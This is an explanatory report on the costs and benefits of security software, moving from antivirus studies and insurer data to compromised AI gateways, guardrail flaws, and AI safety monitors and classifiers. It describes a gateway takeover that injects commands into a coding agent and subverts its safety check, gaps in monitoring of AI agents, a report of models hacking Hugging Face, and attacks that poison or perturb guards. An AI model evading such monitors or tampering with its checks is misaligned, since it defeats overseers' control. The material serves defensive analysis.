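Laboratories test antivirus products on collections of known malware, and good products detect nearly all of it. O'Callahan (2017), a software developer, showed how much the results depend on the collection. In one test, Microsoft's product caught about 97% of the samples and the best product 99.9%. If a fifth of real attacks used new malware that no product recognised, those scores would drop to 77.6% and 79.9%. O'Callahan also objected that such tests don't measure how much a product slows computers, the legitimate content it blocks or any security holes it adds.

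*A Clinical Study of Risk Factors Related to Malware Infections* (Lalonde Lévesque, Nsiempba et al., 2013) was more like a medical trial. The researchers sold 50 people in Montreal identical laptops with Trend Micro's antivirus software, and refunded the price to those who completed the study. For four months the participants used the laptops as they liked and brought them in once a month for inspection.

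The software detected malware on 19 of the 50 laptops, or 38%. The researchers then looked for what it had missed and found 18 unwanted programs on ten laptops. Sixteen of these were adware or similar nuisances. At least one of the other two was malware, a fake antivirus program that asked for the user's payment details.

The researchers concluded that at least 38% of the users would have been infected without antivirus software. The data don't fully support this, because the study had no comparison group without antivirus software. Some of the detected files might never have run, some may have been false positives, and people without a scanner might have been more careful about what they downloaded. Trend Micro also paid for part of the study.

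*Microsoft Security Intelligence Report Volume 14* (Alyias, Henry and colleagues, 2013) reported that in the second half of 2012, computers without up-to-date antivirus software were on average 5.5 times as likely to report an infection as protected ones. The data came from hundreds of millions of computers running Microsoft's Malicious Software Removal Tool, which most of them receive through Windows Update. The tool removes common malware and, if the owner agrees, reports whether the computer has working antivirus software. About 24% of the computers had none or had an outdated product. Each month, the tool cleaned between 11.6 and 13.6 of every 1,000 unprotected computers, compared with 1.4 to 3.8 of every 1,000 protected ones.

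Part of that difference has other causes. Alyias and colleagues mention that some malware turns off antivirus software after infecting a computer, which then counts as unprotected, and that some users turn it off to run programs it would block. The removal tool also looks only for selected, widespread kinds of malware, which are the kinds that any antivirus product is most likely to detect.

A 2009 study by the security company SurfRight, which Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues cite, found a much smaller difference. Over 55 days, about 107,000 people ran SurfRight's scanner. It found infections on 32% of the computers with up-to-date antivirus software and 46% of those without protection, a ratio of 1.4. This sample was biased too, since people often run a second scanner when they suspect an infection. SurfRight also had a commercial interest in finding what other products had missed.

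Expired subscriptions offer a slightly more reliable comparison, because malware did not cause them to lapse. SC Magazine's *Microsoft report explores dangers of running expired security software* gives Microsoft's infection rates for Windows 8 and 8.1 computers outside company networks: 0.6% with current software, 2.2% with expired software and 2.4% with none. Microsoft took this as a reason to renew. But an expired scanner still recognises old malware, so it is odd that its users were infected almost as often as people with no scanner. Either the newest signatures provide most of the protection, or people who let subscriptions lapse are careless in other ways.

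In 2016 Lalonde Lévesque, Fernandez and colleagues, one of them at Microsoft and another formerly there, presented a method for comparing antivirus products on real users' computers. They wanted to measure how results vary with the user's actions, the computer's configuration and the type of threat, because laboratory tests measure this poorly. But comparing products does not give a value for P. That requires data from computers without antivirus, whose owners are likely to differ from people who use it.

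Up-to-date antivirus software very probably prevented infections on ordinary PCs in these years, since all the comparisons support this despite having different biases. The size of the effect is much less certain, and none of these studies measured what an infection cost.

### What insurers' claims show about VPNs and firewalls

Insurers know which customers were attacked and how much the attacks cost. Two American cyber insurers, Coalition and At-Bay, also scan their customers' systems from the internet and publish comparisons between products. The figures below come from Coalition's *The State of Active Insurance* (2024) and two news articles. Help Net Security's *Backup strategies are working, and ransomware gangs are responding with data theft* (2026) covers Coalition's latest claims report, and Techzine's *Complex VPNs make companies more vulnerable* covers At-Bay's product rankings.

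| Source and year of data | Customers with | Compared with | How much likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition, 2023 | Cisco ASA firewall exposed to the internet | Not stated | Nearly 5 times, any claim |
| Coalition, 2023 | Fortinet device exposed to the internet | Not stated | 2 times, any claim |
| Help Net Security, 2025 | VPN login page exposed to the internet | No such page | 3 to 4 times, any incident |
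| Help Net Security, 2025 | Remote desktop exposed to the internet | No such exposure | 3 to 8 times, any claim |
| Techzine, mainly 2024 | VPN device on their own premises | Cloud VPN or none | 3.7 times, ransomware |

At-Bay customers with Cisco or Citrix VPNs were 6.8 times as likely to suffer ransomware as those with no detectable VPN, the highest such ratio in At-Bay's *6 Key Findings from the 2025 InsurSec Rankings Report*.

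Company size alone could explain a good part of these ratios, so they do not measure the harm that the devices cause. A business with no VPN is probably small, and in 2024 At-Bay's largest customers had about 5.5 times as many ransomware claims per policy as its smallest, according to figures in At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026). At-Bay does not say whether it compared businesses of similar size.

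The risk also depends on which products attackers target. Coalition's ratio for Cisco ASA was about 2.5 in 2021 and 2022 but doubled in 2023, according to TechTarget. By then the ransomware group Akira was exploiting Cisco flaws, including one that Cisco had fixed in 2020. In the second half of 2025 Akira attacked SonicWall devices instead, and At-Bay found a SonicWall device at 86% of the group's victims that year. A company that had switched from Cisco to SonicWall because of the 2023 figures would have been worse off.

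Poor maintenance is another explanation. Customers with a single unrepaired critical flaw of any kind were 33% more likely to make a claim, according to Coalition's *The Double-Edged Sword of Using Boundary Devices*. Many intruders log in with a stolen password and need no flaw. Compromised credentials accounted for 27% of Coalition's ransomware cases in 2025, and software exploits for 38%.

At-Bay reports that VPNs were the entry point for 73% of ransomware claims in 2025, up from 38% in 2023. A share can rise simply because other routes close, but At-Bay's index of total ransomware claims, which sets 2021 at 100, also rose over that period, from 83 to 99. If the claims with a known entry point are typical, the danger from VPNs did grow, since ransomware through them rose from about 32 to 72 points on the index, while ransomware by all other routes fell from about 51 to 27.

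Protective software is partly responsible for the fall in attacks through the other routes. None of At-Bay's ransomware claims in 2025 began with an email, which At-Bay attributes to better filtering and to attackers' preference for easier routes.

Only about 1.5% of Coalition's customers made any claim in 2025, and 0.32% made a ransomware claim, with an average loss of $262,000. Ransomware losses therefore averaged about $840 per customer for the year. VPNs were the way in for 59% of the ransomware cases where Coalition could confirm the technology. If the same share applies to all the cases, ransomware through VPNs cost about $500 per customer. Many VPN owners could reasonably pay that for remote access, although the average covers businesses with very different risks.

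Both insurers sell round-the-clock monitoring, directly or through an affiliate, and both recommend replacing VPN devices with cloud services. Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) argues that more security tools are not making businesses safer, because incidents have doubled in five years. But attackers also changed over that period, and the article recommends Coalition's own approach. Coalition's *2025 Cyber Claims Report* (2025) credits that approach for its customers having 73% fewer claims than the industry average, but also lists "data-driven risk selection" among the company's methods. An insurer that selects safer customers will have fewer claims regardless of its other methods. Still, insurers lose money if they misjudge which products are dangerous, so their figures deserve more trust than a vendor's advertising.

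### Fewer products or better monitoring

Ormandy advised customers to keep Sophos off important systems, but the case for running fewer products applies to other vendors too. Each added product brings its own parsers, privileges and updates, and therefore its own A and F, while its P covers only the attacks that the existing protection would have missed. According to O'Callahan's adjusted figures, replacing Microsoft's scanner with the best competitor would stop about two more attacks in every hundred, which is a small gain in return for running another company's driver and update channel.

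The argument for removing a security tool is weaker when the tool has no substitute. Without EDR, an intruder who gets past the other defences may go unseen. Attackers spent more than seven months on Barracuda's mail gateways, a type of device that rarely has EDR. At-Bay, which sells monitoring, describes an intruder who used stolen VPN credentials to probe 126 of a customer's computers at 2:10 a.m. The monitoring team noticed within ten minutes and had shut the intruder out within fifteen. The example is the seller's own, but few companies have staff awake at that hour to do the same.

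In At-Bay's data, 60% of Akira's victims already had a leading EDR product. Critics could cite this figure against EDR, but it means little without knowing how many other businesses had such a product. Suppose 1,000 businesses own a vulnerable gateway and Akira hits 100 of them, 60 of which have EDR. If 800 of the 1,000 have EDR, the attack rate is 7.5% with it and 20% without it. If only 400 have it, the rates are 15% and 6.7%, and EDR looks harmful.

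At-Bay also found that the only Akira victims to escape full encryption had EDR with round-the-clock monitoring. It doesn't say how many monitored businesses Akira encrypted anyway, so the finding is evidence that monitoring helps, but not of how much.

Whether replacing a VPN reduces harm depends largely on what replaces it. Exposing remote desktop directly to the internet looks at least as risky as exposing a VPN login page, and Coalition still calls boundary devices "a critical tool". A cloud service removes the device that attackers scan for, and its provider can patch every customer at once, but those customers then share another point of failure. A business that switches to one may reduce its own expected loss while adding to the total loss from a failure that hits every customer at once.

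The stronger arguments favor keeping at least one tool that can detect an intruder and not adding a second product that does the same job as the first.

### Data that would settle more of it

A randomised trial would deal with most of the confounding. Forbidding companies to protect themselves would be unethical, but an insurer could offer a random half of its customers free monitoring or a discount for replacing a VPN device. It could then compare all the customers who received the offer, including those who declined it, with those who did not receive it.

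Such a trial would have to be large. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues thought that 200 users per product would be enough to compare antivirus software, because malware is common, but ransomware claims are rare. At Coalition's rate of 0.32% a year, an insurer would need about 15,000 businesses in each group for an 80% chance of detecting, within a year, the effect of a measure that halved the risk. It would need more if only some of them accepted the offer. Coalition and At-Bay each insure enough businesses to attempt this.

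The insurer would also have to record outages caused by security tools, including those too short to justify a claim, so that the same records cover F, A and P. For customers without claims, it would need to know which products they had and when they installed fixes.

A failure that happens once in 20 years is too rare to measure in a trial of practical length. Estimating its cost requires counting the hospitals, airlines and banks that depend on each product, and working out how many in the same city or on the same route would stop together. Even the $5.4 billion estimate for the July 2024 CrowdStrike outage leaves out the effects of such simultaneous stoppages on others.

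## Compromised scanners and flawed guardrail software around AI systems, 2024 to 2026

Organisations now use security software to protect their AI models, and between 2024 and 2026 some of it failed in ways already seen in antivirus products and security appliances. Researchers found flaws that let attackers run their own code in this software, and criminals broke into its suppliers. The cases below all involve hostile code, though AI guards also produce false positives.

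### What guardrails and gateways can reach

A guardrail is software that checks what goes into or comes out of an AI model and can block or change it. Guardrails AI, a widely used open-source library from a company of the same name, can check, for example, that a model's answers follow a required format or a safety policy. Developers build the library into their application, where it can access whatever the application can. According to Gurucul's *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package*, that often includes cloud passwords and API keys, the codes that programs use to identify themselves to online services.

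An AI gateway is a separate server that relays an organisation's requests to AI models. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway from BerriAI, gives applications one format for more than 100 model providers. Companies use it to manage keys and costs centrally and to avoid depending on one provider, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*.

For example, suppose an employee asks an internal chatbot to summarise a customer's complaint:

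1. The chatbot sends the prompt to the gateway with a key that the gateway itself issued.
2. The gateway checks that the key is valid and that the chatbot is within its budget.
3. A guardrail examines the prompt and removes the customer's card number.
4. The gateway attaches the company's own key for the model provider and forwards the prompt.
5. The answer comes back through the gateway, where a guardrail can check it too.

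This arrangement improves security because the chatbot never sees the provider's key and the company can cut off one application without affecting the others. But the gateway has to read every prompt and answer, much like the antivirus products that decrypted web traffic, and it holds the keys to every provider. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* explains that LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys in its database, but that an intruder on the server can also get the key that decrypts them. If the gateway also connects AI agents (models that carry out tasks by using other software) to their tools, it holds the passwords for those tools too.

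An intruder could also alter the answers. Obsidian demonstrated this with Claude Code, a coding agent that runs commands on a developer's computer. The researchers took over a test gateway, and when the developer typed only "hello", they made it replace the model's answer with a command of their own. An automatic safety check was supposed to review each command, but its requests went through the same gateway, so the researchers could tamper with those too.

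### A specification file that ran as code

Guardrails AI let developers describe the output they wanted in a RAIL file, an XML specification. The file could list validators, which are individual checks, and give each one arguments such as a maximum length. If an argument was in curly braces, the library passed it to `eval`, a function that runs whatever text it receives as Python code.

The AI security company HiddenLayer found the flaw CVE-2024-45858 and gave it a severity score of 7.8 out of 10 in *Eval on XML parameters allows arbitrary code execution when loading RAIL file* (2024). When a RAIL file was loaded, `eval` ran the code in a validator's arguments, so an argument of `{5 * 20}` gave the validator the number 100. It would also have run an instruction to delete files or send a password to a stranger.

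To exploit the flaw, an attacker had to persuade a developer to load a malicious file, perhaps by recommending it on a forum. Sending a prompt would not normally have worked, because the flaw was in the code that read specifications, not the code that checked prompts.

Python prevents most of the memory errors behind the parser flaws in antivirus scanners, but it does not protect a program that is written to run outside text as code. Barracuda's mail filter had a similar flaw in how it handled the names of archived files.

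HiddenLayer first contacted the project on 8 July 2024, and version 0.5.10 fixed the flaw ten weeks later. HiddenLayer's advisory listed versions 0.2.9 to 0.5.0 as affected, but the Python advisory database extends the range to 0.5.9, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1432*. A developer who relied on the original advisory might have wrongly considered version 0.5.5 safe.

### From a vulnerability scanner to an AI gateway

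In March 2026 attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, an open-source security scanner from Aqua Security that searches software for known flaws. Many projects run Trivy in their pipeline, the automated steps that build, test and publish each new version.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How long the malicious version was available |
|---|---|---|
| Late February | Attackers stole an access token from Trivy's pipeline | |
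| 1 March | The Trivy team disclosed the theft and began replacing its credentials | |
| 19 March | Attackers altered 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's main GitHub Action | About 12 hours |
| 19 March | They altered all seven tags of a second Action, which installs Trivy | About 4 hours |
| 19 March | They released a malicious Trivy program, version 0.69.4 | About 3 hours |
| 22 March | They released two more malicious versions as Docker images, which are ready-to-run packages | About 10 hours |
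| 24 March | They released malicious versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 of LiteLLM | About 2½ hours |

A misconfiguration in Trivy's pipeline made the first theft possible, according to Aqua Security's *Update* (2026). The team then replaced its credentials over several days instead of cancelling them all at once. The maintainers' advisory, GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), suggests that the attackers may have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials.

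A GitHub Action is a ready-made step that other projects can add to their pipelines. Projects usually choose a version by its tag, a label such as 0.34.2, which anyone with sufficient rights can point to different code. By moving the tags, the attackers changed what thousands of existing pipelines might run without anyone at those projects installing an update.

The altered Action searched the pipeline's memory and more than 50 file locations for passwords and keys, sent them to the attackers, and then ran the real scan, so users saw the results they expected. The attackers had also copied the authors' names, dates and descriptions from the original versions, so the project's history looked normal at a glance.

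The attackers left only tag 0.35.0 unchanged. The advisory on GitHub credits a setting that locks finished releases, which the team had turned on two weeks earlier. Aqua Security also gives another explanation, which is that the attackers had built their versions from the code this tag already pointed to, so they had reason to leave it alone. It warns that GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge next to the malicious tags too. Projects could protect themselves more reliably by specifying the code's hash instead of a tag.

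LiteLLM's developers used Trivy to check their own software. In *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), the company's chief executive, Krrish Dholakia, and its technical chief, Ishaan Jaff, described three weaknesses in their pipeline. They had not pinned Trivy to a fixed version, all the steps shared one environment, and that environment held the long-lived passwords for publishing new versions of LiteLLM.

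A scanner does not need publishing passwords, but the malicious copy of Trivy could read them because it ran in the same environment. Giving it that access violated the principle of least privilege and would have been dangerous with any compromised tool, not just a security tool.

Dholakia and Jaff present this as their current understanding. They do not give the date of the scan, but it probably took place on 19 March or from 22 to 23 March, the only times the malicious versions were available. The altered tags were probably not involved, because LiteLLM's pipeline ran on CircleCI, a different service. The attackers therefore seem to have reached LiteLLM through the malicious Trivy program itself.

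The attackers then bypassed the pipeline and uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, the public index most Python developers install packages from. The malware collected passwords, cloud keys and other secrets. In version 1.82.7, it ran when an application used the gateway code. Version 1.82.8 ran it whenever Python started, even for programs that did not use LiteLLM, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026).

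### How many systems were exposed

Accounts differ on how long the exposure lasted. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the first upload at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and says that PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. Kaspersky's *Supply chain attack via Trivy and LiteLLM* gives about five hours, apparently counting until the packages were deleted at 16:00.

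PyPI's figure is the most credible because PyPI runs the index and carried out the quarantine. By its timeline, the first report arrived 79 minutes after the upload, so no one had reported the malware when LiteLLM's 40 minutes ended. The company FutureSearch, which made that first report, also noted in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that someone using the LiteLLM owner's account had closed a public discussion of the malware while hundreds of bots flooded it with messages.

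In those two and a half hours, people and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI normally records about 1,700 LiteLLM installations a minute, or roughly 258,000 in that time. So about 46% of installations probably took the newest version automatically, which falls within PyPI's estimate of 40% to 50%. The number of victims must be lower than 119,000, since one pipeline can install a package many times a day, but nobody has published a reliable count.

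The malicious packages did not affect users of LiteLLM's cloud service or its official Docker image, which pinned the versions of its components. Many people who ran LiteLLM as a gateway were therefore safe. Those at risk were developers who installed it as a library, sometimes without knowing that another package required it.

CSA Singapore's *Ongoing 'TeamPCP' Supply-Chain Campaign* (2026) attributes the whole campaign to a group called TeamPCP. Between the attacks on Trivy and LiteLLM, the group spread a worm through JavaScript packages and altered tools from Checkmarx, another seller of security scanners. On 27 March it compromised Telnyx, a telephone software package. Kaspersky reports that the attackers claimed to have stolen more than half a million accounts, though they had reason to exaggerate.

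### Waiting before installing

Aqua Security had no sign that the attack affected its commercial products. They use a separate copy of Trivy, which receives new code only after a delay and a security review. The delay protected paying customers from the malware that users of the free version got at once.

PyPI now recommends a similar delay to everyone, which it calls a "dependency cooldown". For instance, a developer can tell the installer to ignore any package version less than three days old, which would have kept out both malicious LiteLLM versions. PyPI warns that a delay is harmful when a new version fixes a flaw that attackers are already using, so developers should let security fixes through.

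McAfee's customers faced the objection that delaying an update works only if somebody else installs it first. This is less of a problem for PyPI, because security researchers regularly scan new packages and can find malware without running it on a working system. But users filed 13 reports about LiteLLM, so early installers still provide part of the warning.

LiteLLM stopped releasing new versions until 30 March, when it published 1.83.0 from a rebuilt pipeline. The developers separated scanning from publishing and began replacing permanent passwords with short-lived ones. They also started signing their Docker images so that users can check where an image came from. Separating scanning from publishing would have done the most to stop this attack, because a compromised scanner could then have stolen only what the scanning step needed.

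### Two problems at Guardrails AI in May 2026

Developers can install validators from Guardrails AI's online catalogue, the Hub. Each package comes with a manifest, a file that describes its contents. The manifest can name a script to run after installation, and the installer ran this script without checking it, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-31233* (2026). Anyone able to publish a malicious package on the Hub could therefore run code on the computer of a developer who installed it.

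The advisory rates this flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10, which seems too high. The score is based on an attacker needing no special rights and no action by the victim, but according to the advisory's own description, the attacker must be able to publish on the Hub and the victim must install the package. A malicious validator could also do damage as soon as an application used it, even if the installer ran no script, because a validator is itself a program. The flaw would still matter on a machine that installs validators without using them, such as one that only builds the application.

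In mid-June, GitLab listed Guardrails AI versions up to 0.6.7 as affected and gave no fix. The software had reached version 0.10 by then, and it is unclear which versions after 0.6.7 have the flaw.

The second problem was a malicious version of Guardrails AI, 0.10.1, which someone published on PyPI at about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 11 May. The project's advisory, reproduced in GitHub's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026), reports that researchers identified it within about two hours and that PyPI quarantined the project. The maintainers told anyone who had installed it to treat the computer as potentially compromised, replace every password and key on it, and return to version 0.10.0. Two days later, they cancelled all keys for the Hub and for Snowglobe, another of their services.

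The maintainers found no evidence that the attackers had taken user data through Guardrails AI's systems, but the malware ran on users' own computers and could have sent data out without using those systems. The advisory does not estimate how many people installed the package.

Gurucul, a security company, compared the malicious version with the previous one and found about 15 added lines in a single file. On Linux, these lines downloaded and ran a second program as soon as an application loaded the library. According to Gurucul's summary of a longer document from the maintainers, an attacker had stolen the GitHub token of an employee at the maintainers' company and used it to start pipelines in several of the company's projects. The pipelines exposed publishing credentials, which the attacker used to release the malicious version.

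Google's open-source security team attributed this attack to TeamPCP as well, according to OSV's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai (PyPI)* (2026). It described the malware as part of a worm that steals credentials and uses them to copy itself into every package it can reach. The employee's token may have come from an earlier victim of the worm, but neither account confirms this.

As with LiteLLM, the attackers did not need to exploit a flaw in the guardrail's code. The malware was in version 0.10.1, so reviewing every line of 0.10.0 would not have protected someone who then updated.

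### A guardrail that could run any program

LiteLLM includes ready-made guardrails and lets administrators write their own in Python. A company might write one that blocks any prompt containing the name of an unannounced product. The gateway runs this code on the requests passing through it.

Guardrail code should be able to inspect a prompt and return a decision, but not open files or read provider keys. LiteLLM tried to enforce this with its own sandbox. Both its route for testing guardrails and its route for creating or updating live ones had serious flaws.

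The test route compared the code with a list of forbidden patterns. The security company X41 D-Sec showed that an attacker could get around the list by changing the code as it ran, so that the forbidden text never appeared in what LiteLLM checked. This flaw, CVE-2026-40217, is an example of why Saltzer and Schroeder preferred lists of what to allow.

The production route was less strict than the test. It did not apply the list, and LiteLLM had left Python's built-in functions available to the code. Obsidian Security found this variant and counted it as part of CVE-2026-40217, but the variant later received its own number, CVE-2026-59821.

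In either case, the attacker's code ran with the gateway's privileges. In the default Docker image, it ran as root, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-40217* (2026).

Obsidian reported its findings on 19 February 2026. Within five days BerriAI had written a first patch, which limited both routes to administrators. It did not replace the list of forbidden patterns until April, when it switched to RestrictedPython, an existing tool that allows only a limited form of Python. By 1 April Obsidian had still received no answer, although it had also asked publicly whether the report had arrived.

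### Why one flaw scored both 2.1 and 7.2

Security teams often use severity scores to decide which flaws to patch first. The GitHub advisory lists CVE-2026-59821 at 2.1, or "low", while Red Hat, which sells software that includes LiteLLM, rated it 7.2. *CVE-2026-59821* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, shows both scores.

Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026) shows the ratings behind GitHub's score, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59821* gives its own:

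| Rating | GitHub | Red Hat |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the scoring system | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Can an attacker work over the network? | Yes | Yes |
| Rights the attacker needs | High | High |
| Does the attack depend on special conditions? | Yes | No separate rating in this version |
| Damage to secrecy, integrity and availability | Low for all three | High for all three |
| Score | 2.1 | 7.2 |

Red Hat and GitHub agree that an attacker normally needs administrator rights, but they disagree, mainly about the damage. If Red Hat had rated the damage as low and changed nothing else, the version 3.1 formula would have given 4.7. About half of the gap between their scores therefore comes from the damage ratings, and the rest from the newer scoring system and the special conditions GitHub considered.

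A low score is defensible because the guardrail flaw added little to what LiteLLM administrators could already do. The gateway lets them register tools that it starts as local programs, which gives them another way to run programs on the server. Obsidian found that this still allowed arbitrary commands in version 1.88.0 and considered it a trade-off, not a bug.

Red Hat's damage rating is still more convincing. It reasoned that an attacker who can run any Python code in the gateway can read all its secrets and change or stop its work. Such damage is hard to call low when the server holds a company's provider keys and handles all its prompts.

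The requirement for administrator rights also did not always keep other users out. If the owner had not set a master key, the gateway could treat any caller as an administrator, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026). Before version 1.82.0, an ordinary user could also reach the guardrail routes through another flaw. X41 D-Sec scored the test-route flaw at 8.7 on the basis that any logged-in user could exploit it.

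The low score probably did little harm. BerriAI had fixed the second flaw in version 1.82.0, more than three months before the public record appeared on 8 July. CISA knew of no attacks that used the flaw, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026). But a company that updated to the newest version on 24 March to get such fixes could have installed TeamPCP's malware instead.

### Flaws elsewhere in the gateway

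LiteLLM also had serious flaws in 2026 outside its guardrails. The table lists three of them after the two guardrail flaws:

| Flaw | Part of LiteLLM | Who could exploit it | Complete fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-40217 | Guardrail testing | Administrators by default, or any user through another flaw in early versions | 1.83.10 |
| CVE-2026-59821 | Guardrail creation and updates | The same | 1.82.0 |
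| CVE-2026-47101 | Keys that the gateway issues | Any user | 1.83.14 |
| CVE-2026-47102 | User accounts | An organisation's administrator, or any user through CVE-2026-47101 | 1.83.10 |
| CVE-2026-42271 | Preview of tool servers | Anyone with a valid key | 1.83.7 |

CVE-2026-47101 let users issue themselves keys with more rights than their accounts had, and CVE-2026-47102 let them change their role to administrator. Both are common errors in web applications. Obsidian found that one part of the program was written as if another part had already checked the user's rights. An ordinary user could combine these flaws with the guardrail flaw to take over the server.

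CVE-2026-42271 was in a feature for testing tool servers, which are programs that give an AI model access to other software. Users could test a server before saving its settings. Those settings could include a command to start the server, and the gateway ran that command for anyone with a valid key, whatever their role. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 8 June 2026 and gave federal agencies two weeks to deal with it, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026).

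It is the only flaw in the table that these records show attackers using, but it should not count as evidence that attackers are exploiting AI guardrails, because a company that had never used a guardrail would still have been exposed to it. An attack through the guardrails would have done much the same damage, though, because they ran on the same server as everything else, next to the same keys.

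## Which lessons carry over to safeguards around AI systems

LiteLLM and Guardrails AI are conventional programs and failed in conventional ways. In 2026, many safeguards around AI systems are themselves AI models, and some can only return a verdict. How far the history of antivirus software applies to each safeguard depends on what it can read, change and stop, and on who can update it.

### What each safeguard can do

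A classifier sorts content into categories such as safe and unsafe. AI companies use classifiers to check requests to a model, its answers, or both. Some, often called guard models, are language models trained for this job. Others are probes, small programs that read the numbers a model produces internally.

Probes need little extra computing because the main model has already done most of it. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, Google DeepMind's probes did at least as well as a general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the probes passed 8% of the traffic to Flash for a second check, the combination made fewer errors than Flash alone. Anthropic's classifiers use the same two-stage approach, but they examine the request and the answer together, while DeepMind's probes examine only the request.

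IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (March 2026) described an activity monitor that reviewed AI agents' sessions after they had ended and sent suspicious cases to staff. This kind of monitor can reveal damage but cannot prevent it.

OpenAI tightened its monitoring that summer. Its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new arrangement. Probes inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass possible problems to increasingly powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's tool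 use and any available reasoning. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that by October had four automated layers before the human response: probes, a model that reviews what the probes flag, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation.

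Anthropic also wants monitors that read a model's internal activity, because written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of a model's thinking. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors that use tools to translate internal activity into text, but its team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

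A tool-permission check compares each action an AI agent proposes with a set of rules before the agent's tools carry it out. It might let an agent read a customer database but require a person's approval before the agent deletes anything. If the rules are fixed, the check can come close to Anderson's reference monitor, because it can cover every action and still be small enough to test thoroughly. A check that uses an AI model to judge each action is more flexible but much harder to verify.

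| Safeguard | What it can read | What it can change | What it can stop | Who usually updates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input or output classifier | Requests, answers or both | Nothing, if it returns only a verdict | One request or answer | The model's provider or the application's developer |
| Probe | The model's internal activity | Nothing | Nothing by itself, but its alert can trigger a block | The company that runs the model |
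| Activity monitor | Tool use, reasoning and sometimes internal activity | Nothing directly | A whole session or training run, often through staff | The company that runs the agents |
| Tool-permission check | Each proposed action | Nothing, unless it can rewrite the action | One action | The agent's developer, while the customer may set the rules |

### Where the comparison is strong

AI safeguards, like antivirus scanners, have to read whatever strangers send. Plain text is simple, but a guardrail that accepts PDFs, images or archives needs parsers, which can have the same memory errors as those in antivirus scanners. At an AI company, hostile data may also come from the company's own model. OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for untrusted code and for any software that an attack could compromise "while processing model outputs".

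Monitors also concentrate access. A monitor that reads every session of a company's coding agents will read source code, internal documents and any password an agent uses. An intruder who took over the monitor could learn more than one who took over any single agent.

Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the check has also been hard for AI companies to meet. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, so some training runs and other uses of its models with tools went unmonitored. It now monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. For Astra, it monitors every use with tools. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, which is a strong incentive to leave some of that work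 unmonitored.

A company that hosts a classifier can change it for all its customers at once, as CrowdStrike did with its detection rules. Customers may have no way to delay the change or return to the previous version. Those who download a guard model and run it themselves can choose when to update, but they share its weaknesses with everyone else who uses that version.

### Where the comparison is weak

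A classifier that returns only a verdict cannot crash a kernel or delete a driver. It usually runs on a server, so recovering from a failure does not require visiting each user's computer. If it stops working, the application can reject the request, let it through or try again. The worst the classifier can do directly is give the wrong answer, and the damage then depends on what other software does with that answer. Wrongly rejecting one message is a nuisance, but automatically closing the customer's account could be serious.

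A length check fixed the coding fault in CrowdStrike's driver, but an AI safety classifier with no coding faults can still reject some harmless requests, because it has learned an imperfect boundary between safe and unsafe content. If its developers make it less strict, it will let more harmful requests through.

This makes a staged rollout less effective. Suppose a guard model wrongly rejects 0.1% of harmless requests and an update doubles that to 0.2%. In the first 1,000 harmless requests, developers should expect two wrong rejections instead of one, which could easily be chance. To be sure the rate had risen, they would need something like 100,000 requests, with about 200 wrong rejections instead of about 100. By contrast, a crash like CrowdStrike's would probably have shown up on the first test machine.

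An average can also hide an error that affects only a few people. If one request in 10,000 is in Welsh and an update makes the guard reject all of them, the overall rate of wrong rejections rises only from 0.1% to about 0.11%. Developers would notice this only if they measured the rate for each language separately.

### Attacks that make a guard reject harmless requests

An attacker can deliberately cause false positives in an AI guard, as researchers did with antivirus scanners in 2017. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) demonstrated two ways of doing this to language model safeguards. In one, the attacker adds crafted text to a user's requests so that the safeguard rejects them. In the other, the attacker poisons the data for fine-tuning, a later stage of training, so that the safeguard learns to reject legitimate requests.

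The researchers tested the attacks on their own computers with public data, not on live services. They pointed out that users could remove the threat by inspecting their client software and configuration files. But few people would think to look there, since an ordinary refusal gives no sign that the request was tampered with.

Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, extended the idea to guards that check images together with text. Their attacker alters harmless photographs and puts them online. When people download one and upload it to an AI service, for instance to edit it, the service rejects their request.

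The attacker does not know what a user will ask about the picture, so the alteration has to work with almost any question. Shi and colleagues achieved this as follows:

1. The guard converts every image into a list of numbers that represents its content. Violent or sexual images have certain features of these lists in common.
2. The attacker collects a varied set of such images and calculates their lists.
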